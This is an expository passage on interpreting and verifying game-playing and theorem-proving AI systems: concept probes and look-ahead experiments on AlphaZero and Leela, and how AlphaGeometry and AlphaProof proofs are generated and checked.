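A good probe score doesn't establish that a network encodes the concept itself, or that it uses the concept to choose a move. Suppose a network records whether the queens are still on the board but nothing else about king safety. Kings are usually safer without queens around, so a probe for king safety could score fairly well, even on new positions from similar games. McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes show correlation and not causation.

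In chess, it is often impossible to change one concept and leave the rest alone. For example, if a queen shields its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

The probes' test positions also came from human games, so high scores are weak evidence about positions that people seldom reach, such as those where KataGo's network failed.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

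A probe can only look for a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people might not have. They began with AlphaZero's search tree, comparing the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. For each comparison they looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that would give the preferred line the higher score at every step t:

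v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and the rejected line. If the search preferred a line because it made the pieces more active, v should behave like a probe for piece activity, without anyone having to name that concept first. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than activations from human games. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI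 Knowledge Gap* reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the remainder, which leaves about 17 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives percentages without names, which correspond to these counts:

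| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four grandmasters together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one by only a single puzzle, but the study had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned that AlphaZero's answers tend to be moves they would normally reject, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. When the team taught the network, they guarded against this kind of general learning by also training it on random positions, but the grandmasters did no such unrelated practice. The preprint used the word "show" to describe the improvement, and the published paper changed it to "suggest", which is more accurate for a study of this size.

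One concept combined restricting the opponent's pieces with creating weaknesses to exploit later. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakened the cover around Black's king, and in one line this let White sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On a different concept, another player found the right move before the lesson and missed one afterwards.

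Schut and colleagues write that the concepts they found in AlphaZero are hard to label without oversimplifying them. They describe one roughly as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board. A grandmaster may therefore learn to use a concept that nobody can write down as a rule, and a reviewer would then have no rule to test against AlphaZero's other moves.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

AlphaZero's designers used the search for planning and the network for judgement, but training makes this division less clear because the network learns to reproduce the search's results. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's activations predict whether the opponent threatens mate in one, which suggested that the network looked at least one move ahead.

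Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went beyond probes by altering the network as it ran. They studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network with search switched off. The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and learned from searches by an earlier model. It keeps separate activations for each square, so the team could look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

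One study of Leela's chess network started from 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4. To choose the sacrifice for the right reason, the network has to take account of the third move, the rook mate.

In the first experiment, the team changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and, at one square in one layer, swapped in the activations from the changed position. If the answer got much worse, that square held information the network was using. In layer 10, a swap on the landing square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to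 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle gave an average drop of 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%. This comparison also left out the landing square of the first move and the square that had been changed.

The second experiment concerned attention heads, which pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. The strength of that connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had much less effect.

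Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece. When the team stopped the rook, knight and bishop heads from using information about where their piece would stand after the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, a probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The objections above would apply to the probe result alone, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it.

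The evidence covers only a selected kind of puzzle. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though the extent of this depends heavily on the position.

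### Planning that the tree does not show

If the network looks ahead, the search tree doesn't contain all of the program's planning. Where a branch stops ten moves deep, the network's move probabilities may depend on a sacrifice and a mate several moves later that appear nowhere in the tree. Its value estimate may depend on them too, since Leela computes both from the same layers, but the experiments measured only its choice of move. Looking ahead in the network also limits control. After a programmer removes castling from the search's rules, the network may still favour moves that are good only because they prepare to castle.

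Evidence that a network looks ahead is not enough to predict its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds a correct solution partway through its computation but loses it before the output. The study concluded that look-ahead can work normally in these cases, but learned preferences for other moves can still override it. On these puzzles, a reviewer who found the winning line in the activations would be wrong to predict that the network would play it.

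Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow more of the computation. They replaced parts of Leela's network with simpler layers in which only a few components are active at a time, which makes it easier to see what each one does. In a detailed case study, the team used these layers to find tactical considerations they could test, and the network appeared to pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel. The replacement layers capture only the main part of the computation, so a flaw could lie in what they leave out.

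### Whether the symbolic part helped

The rules of chess helped researchers a great deal by letting them label any number of positions and change one piece at a time. Puzzles with a single winning line also gave them a definite future move to look for. Stockfish's old evaluation was useful too, because it already expressed human concepts as code. But these advantages come from the game, and researchers would have them even with a network that played chess without search.

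The probing study of AlphaZero and the look-ahead experiments on Leela did not depend on search, although both networks had learned from search results. To find concepts, Schut and colleagues needed the lines that AlphaZero's search rejected, and to teach them, they needed the lines it preferred. The search was also their only standard for a correct answer. Anyone can check a probe for mate threats position by position, because the rules of chess determine whether a player threatens mate. The grandmasters had no comparable way to check whether AlphaZero's quiet moves were best, so if the search had misjudged a position, they would have learned its mistake as the solution.

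## Checking a geometry proof: AlphaGeometry

Readers can check more of a geometry proof than of a quiet chess move, because every line of the proof names the facts it follows from. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, produces such proofs for olympiad problems about points, lines and circles in the plane. Its deduction engine derives the steps of the proof by explicit rules, and a small language model suggests extra points to draw when the engine gets stuck (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

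### The deduction engine

The engine starts with the facts in the problem, such as AB = AC, and derives new ones until it reaches the conclusion or can derive no more. One half of the engine is a deductive database, a list of rules of the form "if X, then Y". A typical rule is that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle between the lines PA and PB equals the angle between QA and QB.

Olympiad proofs also contain long chains of sums of angles and ratios, which such rules handle poorly, so the other half of the engine does algebra. It gives each line a number s, the angle between that line and a fixed direction. An angle between two lines is then a difference, and ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ). Taking logarithms lets the engine treat ratios the same way. It collects these equations in a table and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations.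 From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it finds that b = d. It passes each new equality back to the rules and repeats the process until neither half finds anything new. This usually takes seconds, and at most a few minutes.

### Adding a point

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the system with a textbook theorem: if AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal. The engine starts from AB = AC and doesn't reach the conclusion. The language model then proposes constructing "D as the midpoint of BC". The engine runs again with the added facts that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so their three sides match in pairs, and the angle at B in one equals the angle at C in the other. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

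The model supplied one line of the proof and the engine derived the rest. If the model had proposed a useless point, the engine would have derived irrelevant facts and the program would have tried another construction. On harder problems, the program keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions and extends them for up to 16 rounds.

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so the team generated its own training data. It drew nearly a billion random diagrams, ran the engine on each, and traced every derived fact back to the premises and steps it needed. In one diagram, the engine proved that line HA is perpendicular to line BC by using two other points, D and E, which aren't needed to draw HA and BC. The team moved the construction of D and E from the premises into the proof, making them examples of helpful extra points. After removing duplicates, it had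 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which contained such points. The model, with 151 million weights, trained on all of them and then on the 9 million. None of the test problems appeared in the data.

### Thirty olympiad problems

The test set contains 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000. People translated them by hand into AlphaGeometry's language, which could express 75% of the olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems. To compare programs with contestants, the team converted each contestant's score out of 7 to a fraction of a problem.

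| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Full-angle method | 2 |
| Gröbner bases (algebra) | 4 |
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Deductive database with hand-made heuristics | 9 |
| Wu's method (algebra) | 10 |
| Engine: database and algebraic reasoning | 14 |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| *Average contestant* | 15.2 |
| Engine with hand-made heuristics | 18 |
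| *Average bronze medallist* | 19.3 |
| AlphaGeometry without training on all proofs first | 21 |
| *Average silver medallist* | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry without the final training on extra points | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| *Average gold medallist* | 25.9 |

The engine alone solved 14 problems. Adding the language model let it solve 11 more, while adding 18 heuristics from earlier researchers let it solve 4 more. Training the model on proofs that the engine could find alone also helped, presumably because the model has to suggest points that this engine can use. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of the data, and the same number when its search was 64 times narrower. On a larger and easier set of 231 problems, it solved 98.7%, against 92.2% for the engine with heuristics, so its lead over that version shrank from about 23 percentage points to 6.5.

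### AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the language to cover 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. It can now express moving points, sums of lengths and questions such as "find the angle". It still can't express inequalities, solid geometry or problems with a variable number of points.

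The team also rewrote the engine, cutting its average time on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. They also let it handle two names for the same point. Suppose X is where lines a and b cross, and the task is to show that X lies on a circle. If a direct proof is hard, the model can propose a point X′ where a meets the circle, and the engine can try to prove that X′ lies on b. If it succeeds, X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle.

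The new language model builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and was trained on about 300 million theorems. Several searches with different settings run at once and share any fact they prove about the original diagram. Unlike the first version's model, the new one also receives a list of what the engine has already derived.

The team split some of the 45 olympiad geometry problems from those 25 years, making 50 for AlphaGeometry's language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, compared with 27 for its predecessor, 16 for the new engine alone and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Of the other eight, it attempted two and failed, and the language couldn't express the remaining six. On 30 of the hardest problems that experts had nominated for the olympiad but juries had not used, it solved 20.

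### How much the network contributes

Within three months of AlphaGeometry's publication, its baseline for Wu's method turned out to be too low. Wu's method replaces points with coordinates, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and tests by algebra whether the conclusion follows. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran the method with a different program and solved 15 problems instead of 10, 14 of them within five seconds on a laptop, though they could translate only 26 of the 30 problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 without a neural network, four fewer than the full system. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two together solved 27.

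Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, went further and replaced the network's choice of points. Their program, HAGeo, computes coordinates for the diagram and looks for points with a coincidental property, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds a random selection of these points and runs the engine, repeating this up to 4,096 times per problem. It solved 28 of the 30 problems. With points chosen entirely at random, it still solved 25, which matches AlphaGeometry's reported result.

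Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings, on average harder than the original 30. With a roughly equal number of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 177, choosing points at random solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263. This doesn't show that the network's choices were worse than random ones, because Duan's engine ran about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could treat two points as identical, and AlphaGeometry ran with a much narrower search than in its original test. But a network is clearly unnecessary for the original 30 problems.

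Some of AlphaGeometry 2's results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from trying many constructions on a fast engine. Its model solved 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps. Of the 26 problems that needed an extra point, it solved 2 when the researchers took only its most likely suggestion, without a search, and 9 when they let it make 32 different suggestions.

Better learned guidance still helps on the hardest problems. *TongGeometry*, a system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30 problems with a learned estimate of which partial constructions were promising, and 28 without it. The two extra problems were the hardest in the set. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (late 2025), Zhao, Shen and colleagues trained a general language model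 to work with an engine over as many as 200 exchanges per problem. Their agent, InternGeometry, proposes intermediate claims as well as points and uses the engine's feedback on each. After training on about 13,000 examples, it solved 44 of the 50 problems, including all 42 that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved. It did so partly because its engine has a richer library of theorems, and it had 256 attempts at each problem. HAGeo's results don't cover the 50-problem set, so it isn't yet known how many of those problems heuristics alone would solve.

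An experiment in *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two contributions more clearly. In the experiment, a language model used tools for turning geometry into algebra and tried to write proofs in Lean, the proof assistant. It proved 67 of 200 formal statements, some of which were false. Without the external algebra software it proved 29, and without the translation tools either it proved 19. A stronger model with the same tools proved 145.

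### Checking that the statement is the problem

A reviewer who receives an AlphaGeometry solution should first compare the formal problem with the original, since the engine proves only what the translation describes. The first problem of the 2004 olympiad asks solvers to prove that a point P lies on the side BC of a triangle. AlphaGeometry proved that P, B and C lie on one line, which allows P to be outside the segment. Trinh and colleagues reported this, and also found that the proof never used the premise that a point O is the midpoint of BC, so the program had proved a more general theorem than the translation required. An unused premise may mean that the theorem holds more widely, as here, or that the translation has made the problem too easy.

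The vocabulary can also contain hidden assumptions. In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaGeometry's engine and found that its construction for an isosceles triangle records the equal angles as known facts, along with the equal sides. Anyone who used that construction to prove that the base angles are equal would be assuming the conclusion. Newclid offers a version that records only the equal sides.

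For the first AlphaGeometry, people translated all the problems into its formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini attempt the 44 olympiad problems that their language can express, and it translated 33 correctly. Duan and colleagues tried an earlier OpenAI model on a larger collection. Fewer than 20% of its translations could be processed and also passed a numerical test, in which a program draws the diagram and measures whether the conclusion holds. People repaired the others. The numerical test catches false statements, but a translation can be true and still differ from the problem. The test is also a weak check on unusual cases, such as two points in the same place, because a typical diagram doesn't include them.

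Such cases, which mathematicians call degenerate, are also hard for people to spot. Shen and colleagues asked three experts to compare the 200 Lean statements with the original problems. By majority vote, the experts accepted 157 as faithful, and the prover then refuted 22 of those with counterexamples. In one 2007 olympiad problem, ABCD is a parallelogram, but the formal statement also allowed all four corners to lie on one line with B and C at the same point, and the claim fails in that case. The experts had presumably pictured an ordinary parallelogram. The prover also proved 17 of the 43 statements the experts had rejected, so a proof doesn't guarantee that the statement is faithful.

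### Checking the rules

Sicca and colleagues found that some of the rules AlphaGeometry's engine applies are built into its 16,000 lines of code and aren't mentioned in the published paper, so a reader can't check all the rules in one file. Many of these built-in rules are trivial, such as the rule that perpendicular lines form an angle of 90°, but the proofs depend on them. The code also tested whether two triangles have the same orientation, clockwise or anticlockwise, without showing this in the proof.

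The engine runs that test on a numerical diagram, which it draws with some random choices. According to Sicca and colleagues, those choices can influence the checks and change the proof. So a proof may rest on a fact that the engine measured in one drawing but never derived. *Euclean* (2026), which presents a competing system based on Lean, lists this among AlphaGeometry's soundness problems. It also lists the way the engine checks that points don't lie on a common line, which is to inspect its internal records instead of proving it.

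*Euclean* also calls the rule about angles in a circle incorrect in general, which is true for ordinary angles. If P and Q lie on opposite sides of the chord AB, the angles at P and Q add up to 180° and are usually different, say 50° and 130°. But AlphaGeometry measures angles between whole lines, from the first line to the second, and treats angles that differ by 180° as equal. The angle at Q then counts as −130°, which is the same as 50°, and the rule holds for any four distinct points on a circle. It fails if P and A coincide, because no single line PA exists. The rule's text doesn't say that the points must be distinct, and the first engine relied on treating points with different names as distinct. AlphaGeometry 2 states such conditions in its proofs, for example that two points differ or that two triangles turn the same way. A reviewer can then see them, although the engine still confirms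 them from the diagram.

### Checking the steps without the engine

AlphaGeometry's engine both generates the proof steps and checks them, and at least one published proof contains an error. In the solution to the first problem of 2020, step 9 cites ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE and concludes that two other angles are equal. The step needs ∠ONM and ∠ONE to be the same angle, so M, N and E would have to lie on one line, which the proof never establishes. Duan and colleagues reported the error almost two years after publication and lowered AlphaGeometry's score from 25 to 24. They suspect a programming mistake. Trinh and colleagues had written that the environment verifies each step logically and numerically, but a numerical check can only test whether a fact is true in the drawing, and the unproved fact may well be true there.

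A separate checker would take each step, look up the facts it cites and confirm that the named rule yields the conclusion. Chervonyi and colleagues built something close to this to grade proofs that their language model wrote without help. Their checker gives a fresh copy of the engine only the premises of one step and the rule that step names, then checks the conclusion by measuring the diagram. This would catch a step with a missing premise, provided the engine applies its rules correctly. Errors in the rules or in the engine's code would go undetected, because the checker uses both.

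Lean would avoid that weakness, since its kernel is independent of AlphaGeometry's code, but using it was impractical in 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof, explains that Lean's mathematical library lacked so much about incircles and congruence that many olympiad geometry problems were hard to state. DeepMind therefore gave the geometry problem of the 2024 olympiad to AlphaGeometry 2.

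By August 2026, Shen and colleagues had Lean proofs for 44 olympiad geometry problems. These are new proofs, not translations of AlphaGeometry's. Of the 43 problems from earlier olympiads, their system proved 29 as first formalized. It refuted the initial formal statements of the other 14, then proved them once experts had added the missing conditions.

Many of the algebraic steps in these proofs rest on certificates. In the isosceles theorem, for example, if B is at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (u, v), the premise AB = AC reduces to 4u = 0, and the equality of the base angles reduces to 2uv = 0. Since 2uv = (v/2) × 4u, the second expression must be zero whenever the first is. The factor v/2 is the certificate, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying. In real problems the factors can be very large. Outside software finds them and Lean checks the product, so an error in that software can't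 produce a false proof.

### Reading the proof

People did the most demanding checks on AlphaGeometry's solutions. Its developers used a simple template to turn the solutions into English and sent those for the 2000 and 2015 olympiads to the coach of the United States team, who recommended full marks. The coach did not grade the faulty 2020 proof. Joseph Myers, who chaired the 2024 problem selection committee, gave AlphaGeometry 2's solution that year all seven points. An olympiad gold medallist reviewed HAGeo's proofs.

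The template helps because AlphaGeometry's steps already resemble those of a schoolbook proof. In the 2024 problem, the program added a point E on the line from B through the centre of the inscribed circle, so that AEB is a right angle. This creates pairs of similar triangles that link two angles with no obvious connection. A contestant would more likely have used trigonometry. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model came to suggest E, and a reader can follow each similarity without knowing that.

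Longer proofs are more tiring to read. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the program uses much more elementary tools than people do, which makes its proofs harder to read. The three problems on which contestants scored lowest also needed exceptionally long proofs. One AlphaGeometry 2 solution, to a problem that experts had nominated for the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad, adds thirteen points to the diagram, most of them the centres of circles that few people would draw. Sicca and colleagues gave their engine some of the higher-level theorems that people use, which shortened several proofs but solved no new problems from the set of 30.

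A proof system can offer reliable checking without readability, or the reverse. Wu's method has strong theoretical guarantees but produces pages of polynomials that no one would want to read. AlphaGeometry's faulty proof was readable, which allowed Duan and colleagues to find the exact line that was wrong once somebody read it closely enough.

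## Finding a proof in Lean: AlphaProof

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. It writes its proofs in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks them, whereas AlphaGeometry checks its own proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in November 2025, explains how the team adapted AlphaZero's method to proving theorems in Lean.

### Proof as a game

People who prove theorems in Lean rarely write out the finished proof directly. Lean displays a goal, which is the claim still to prove, along with the hypotheses they may use. They type a tactic, a command that either proves the goal or replaces it with other goals. The proof is finished when no goals remain. Here is the whole game for a simple theorem, that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold:

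| Tactic | What Lean shows next |
|---|---|
| (start) | Goal: P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intro h` | Hypothesis h: P ∧ Q. Goal: Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Two goals, Q and P, each with hypothesis h |
| `exact h.2` | One goal: P |
| `exact h.1` | No goals |

While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term, which the kernel then checks. Some tactics, such as `linarith`, do more complex work. `linarith` looks for a way to prove the goal by adding up known inequalities. A tactic can be a long program with bugs, but the kernel still checks the proof term it produces.

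After `constructor`, a prover can work on Q and P separately and in either order, but some goals depend on each other. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open reimplementation of AlphaProof's method and gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 through a number m that the prover has not yet chosen. This leaves the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Choosing m = 7 proves 2 ≤ m but makes m ≤ 5 false, so the reimplementation keeps such goals together.

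### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It reads the current goals and hypotheses as text, suggests six tactics at a time, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. The team first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs.

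AlphaZero could learn by playing itself because every game of Go starts from the same empty board. A prover needs many different theorems to start from, and people had written few suitable ones in Lean. The team therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, beginning with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. When a problem had an expert translation, AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's version was equivalent to it, and the team added the translations that passed to the training data. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, writing many versions of each problem.

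Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems shortly before the 2024 contest, the system translated 60% correctly on a single attempt, but only a third of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. This matters little for training, because a bad translation is still a precise claim that is either true or false. If the model turns "the sum of two even numbers is even" into "the sum of any two numbers is even", AlphaProof can disprove it with 1 and 2, and the disproof is useful practice. In each attempt, the training program randomly chooses whether AlphaProof tries to prove the statement or its negation.

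The program gives the most weight to statements that AlphaProof has seldom tried or proves on only some attempts. Statements AlphaProof has never proved or disproved get a tenth of that weight, those it proves every time get a thousandth, and those it has disproved get none. The budget for attempting a statement starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

AlphaProof's network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted. Its policy learns to predict the tactics in them, and its value estimate learns to predict how many tactics each goal needed. AlphaZero's network instead learns to match the visit counts of its own search, which depend on its own evaluations.

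This main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks), and the translation took about 100,000. Afterwards the network needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions couldn't match even with far more simulations.

### A tree in which every subgoal counts

AlphaProof's search follows the pattern of AlphaZero's, choosing the option with the highest sum of a value and an exploration bonus. The value of a tactic falls as the expected length of the remaining proof increases. If AlphaProof expects n more tactics, the value is 0.99^(n−1), which is 0.96 for five tactics and 0.61 for fifty.

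The largest change is for tactics that split a goal. To prove that n × m = 0 exactly when n or m is 0, a prover can consider four cases, depending on whether each number is zero. At an ordinary point in the tree, AlphaProof needs only one tactic that works. After a split it has to prove all four cases, much as a forced mate in chess needs an answer to every defence. The search represents these splits as AND nodes, where it favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest by using 1 minus the value. A subgoal fifty tactics from completion scores 0.39 there and one five tactics away scores 0.04, before the bonus. The search tries the hard case first because work on the easy ones is useless if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

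An AND node passes the value of its longest branch up the tree. Two subgoals that need three and seven tactics count as seven, not ten, which encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaZero can list every legal move, but the number of possible Lean tactics is unlimited, so AlphaProof samples six from its network, runs them in Lean, discards any that fail and merges any that lead to the same position. The network's probabilities matter mostly in this sampling, because the search then raises them to the power 1/200. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997 and one of 0.001 becomes 0.966, so an unlikely tactic gets nearly the same bonus as the most likely one. AlphaProof still has a milder version of AlphaGo's problem with low priors, because a tactic with probability 0.001 has only about a 0.6% chance of appearing among the six. With the published settings, the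 search draws another six after about 2,150 visits to the same node and six more after about 6,800.

AlphaZero also has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof has no opponent and can always go back, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt. It stops when it finds a proof or a disproof, or when it runs out of simulations.

AlphaProof then has the standard Lean program check the complete proof from scratch. Kripner and Straka's experience shows why this final check is necessary. The interface their prover used during search did not originally pass each step to the kernel, and it accepted 12 false proofs of problems in their validation set. Standard Lean rejects the example they print.

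### Learning on variants of one problem

When search alone can't solve a problem, AlphaProof trains further on that problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the formal statement, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and then variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This yields hundreds of thousands of statements per problem. A copy of the network then trains in the same loop as before, but only on the target and its variants, until it proves the target or runs out of compute.

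DeepMind tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems in subjects other than geometry and 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The table shows the percentage it solved, by average computation per problem.

| Method and computation | Olympiad algebra | Olympiad number theory | Olympiad combinatorics | All Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
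| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Learning on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Learning on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The bottom row used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from learning. Increasing search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad set. If search kept gaining at the same rate per tenfold increase in computation, a further factor of 1,000 would add about 12 points. Learning on variants added 14.6, only slightly more. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 Olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main training phase.

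Performance on combinatorics problems barely improved. These problems are hard to state in Lean, so AlphaProof probably had fewer faithful examples to learn from, which may be only part of the explanation.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The team froze AlphaProof before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, though they spent the whole first day unable to translate one of the combinatorics problems. The team had asked the judges about this beforehand, and the judges cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. This weakens Marcus's complaint that the human translation was cheating, though someone would still have had to confirm that the automatic versions were right.

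Four of these problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. A wrong guess such as "all integers" is easy to disprove, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

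AlphaProof proved problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and problem 2, in number theory, after training for two to three days on variants of each problem. Contestants had nine hours over two days, and only five of them solved problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of it, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The judges, Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

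### A short proof and some unreadable ones

The second problem of the 2020 Olympiad gives four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof has only two steps, and a mathematician would recognise both. The opening step cites a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. With a, b, c and d as both the numbers and their weights, it gives

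aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²

For 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the left side is about 0.278 and the right side is 0.30. Replacing the left side with the right side removes the variable exponents, so it is enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. Since the four numbers sum to 1, the 1 can be written as (a + b + c + d)³.

A person could finish by expanding the cube. It contains a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d), which is at least a²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) because d ≤ b. Similar comparisons work for b², c² and d², and the cube has positive terms such as 6abc left over, so the inequality is strict. AlphaProof leaves this algebra to `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known facts together and searches for a combination that contradicts the negation of the goal. As hints, AlphaProof supplies the inequality above and four identities about cubes, such as (a − b)³. The file omits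 the algebra, but a reader can see what remains to be proved and work it out by hand.

The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* also prints five Putnam proofs that few people could follow. One proves that among any five points on a sphere, four lie in the same half, counting its edge. The usual argument takes two lines. The great circle through two of the points divides the sphere into halves, and at least two of the other three points lie in the same half or on its edge, which makes four.

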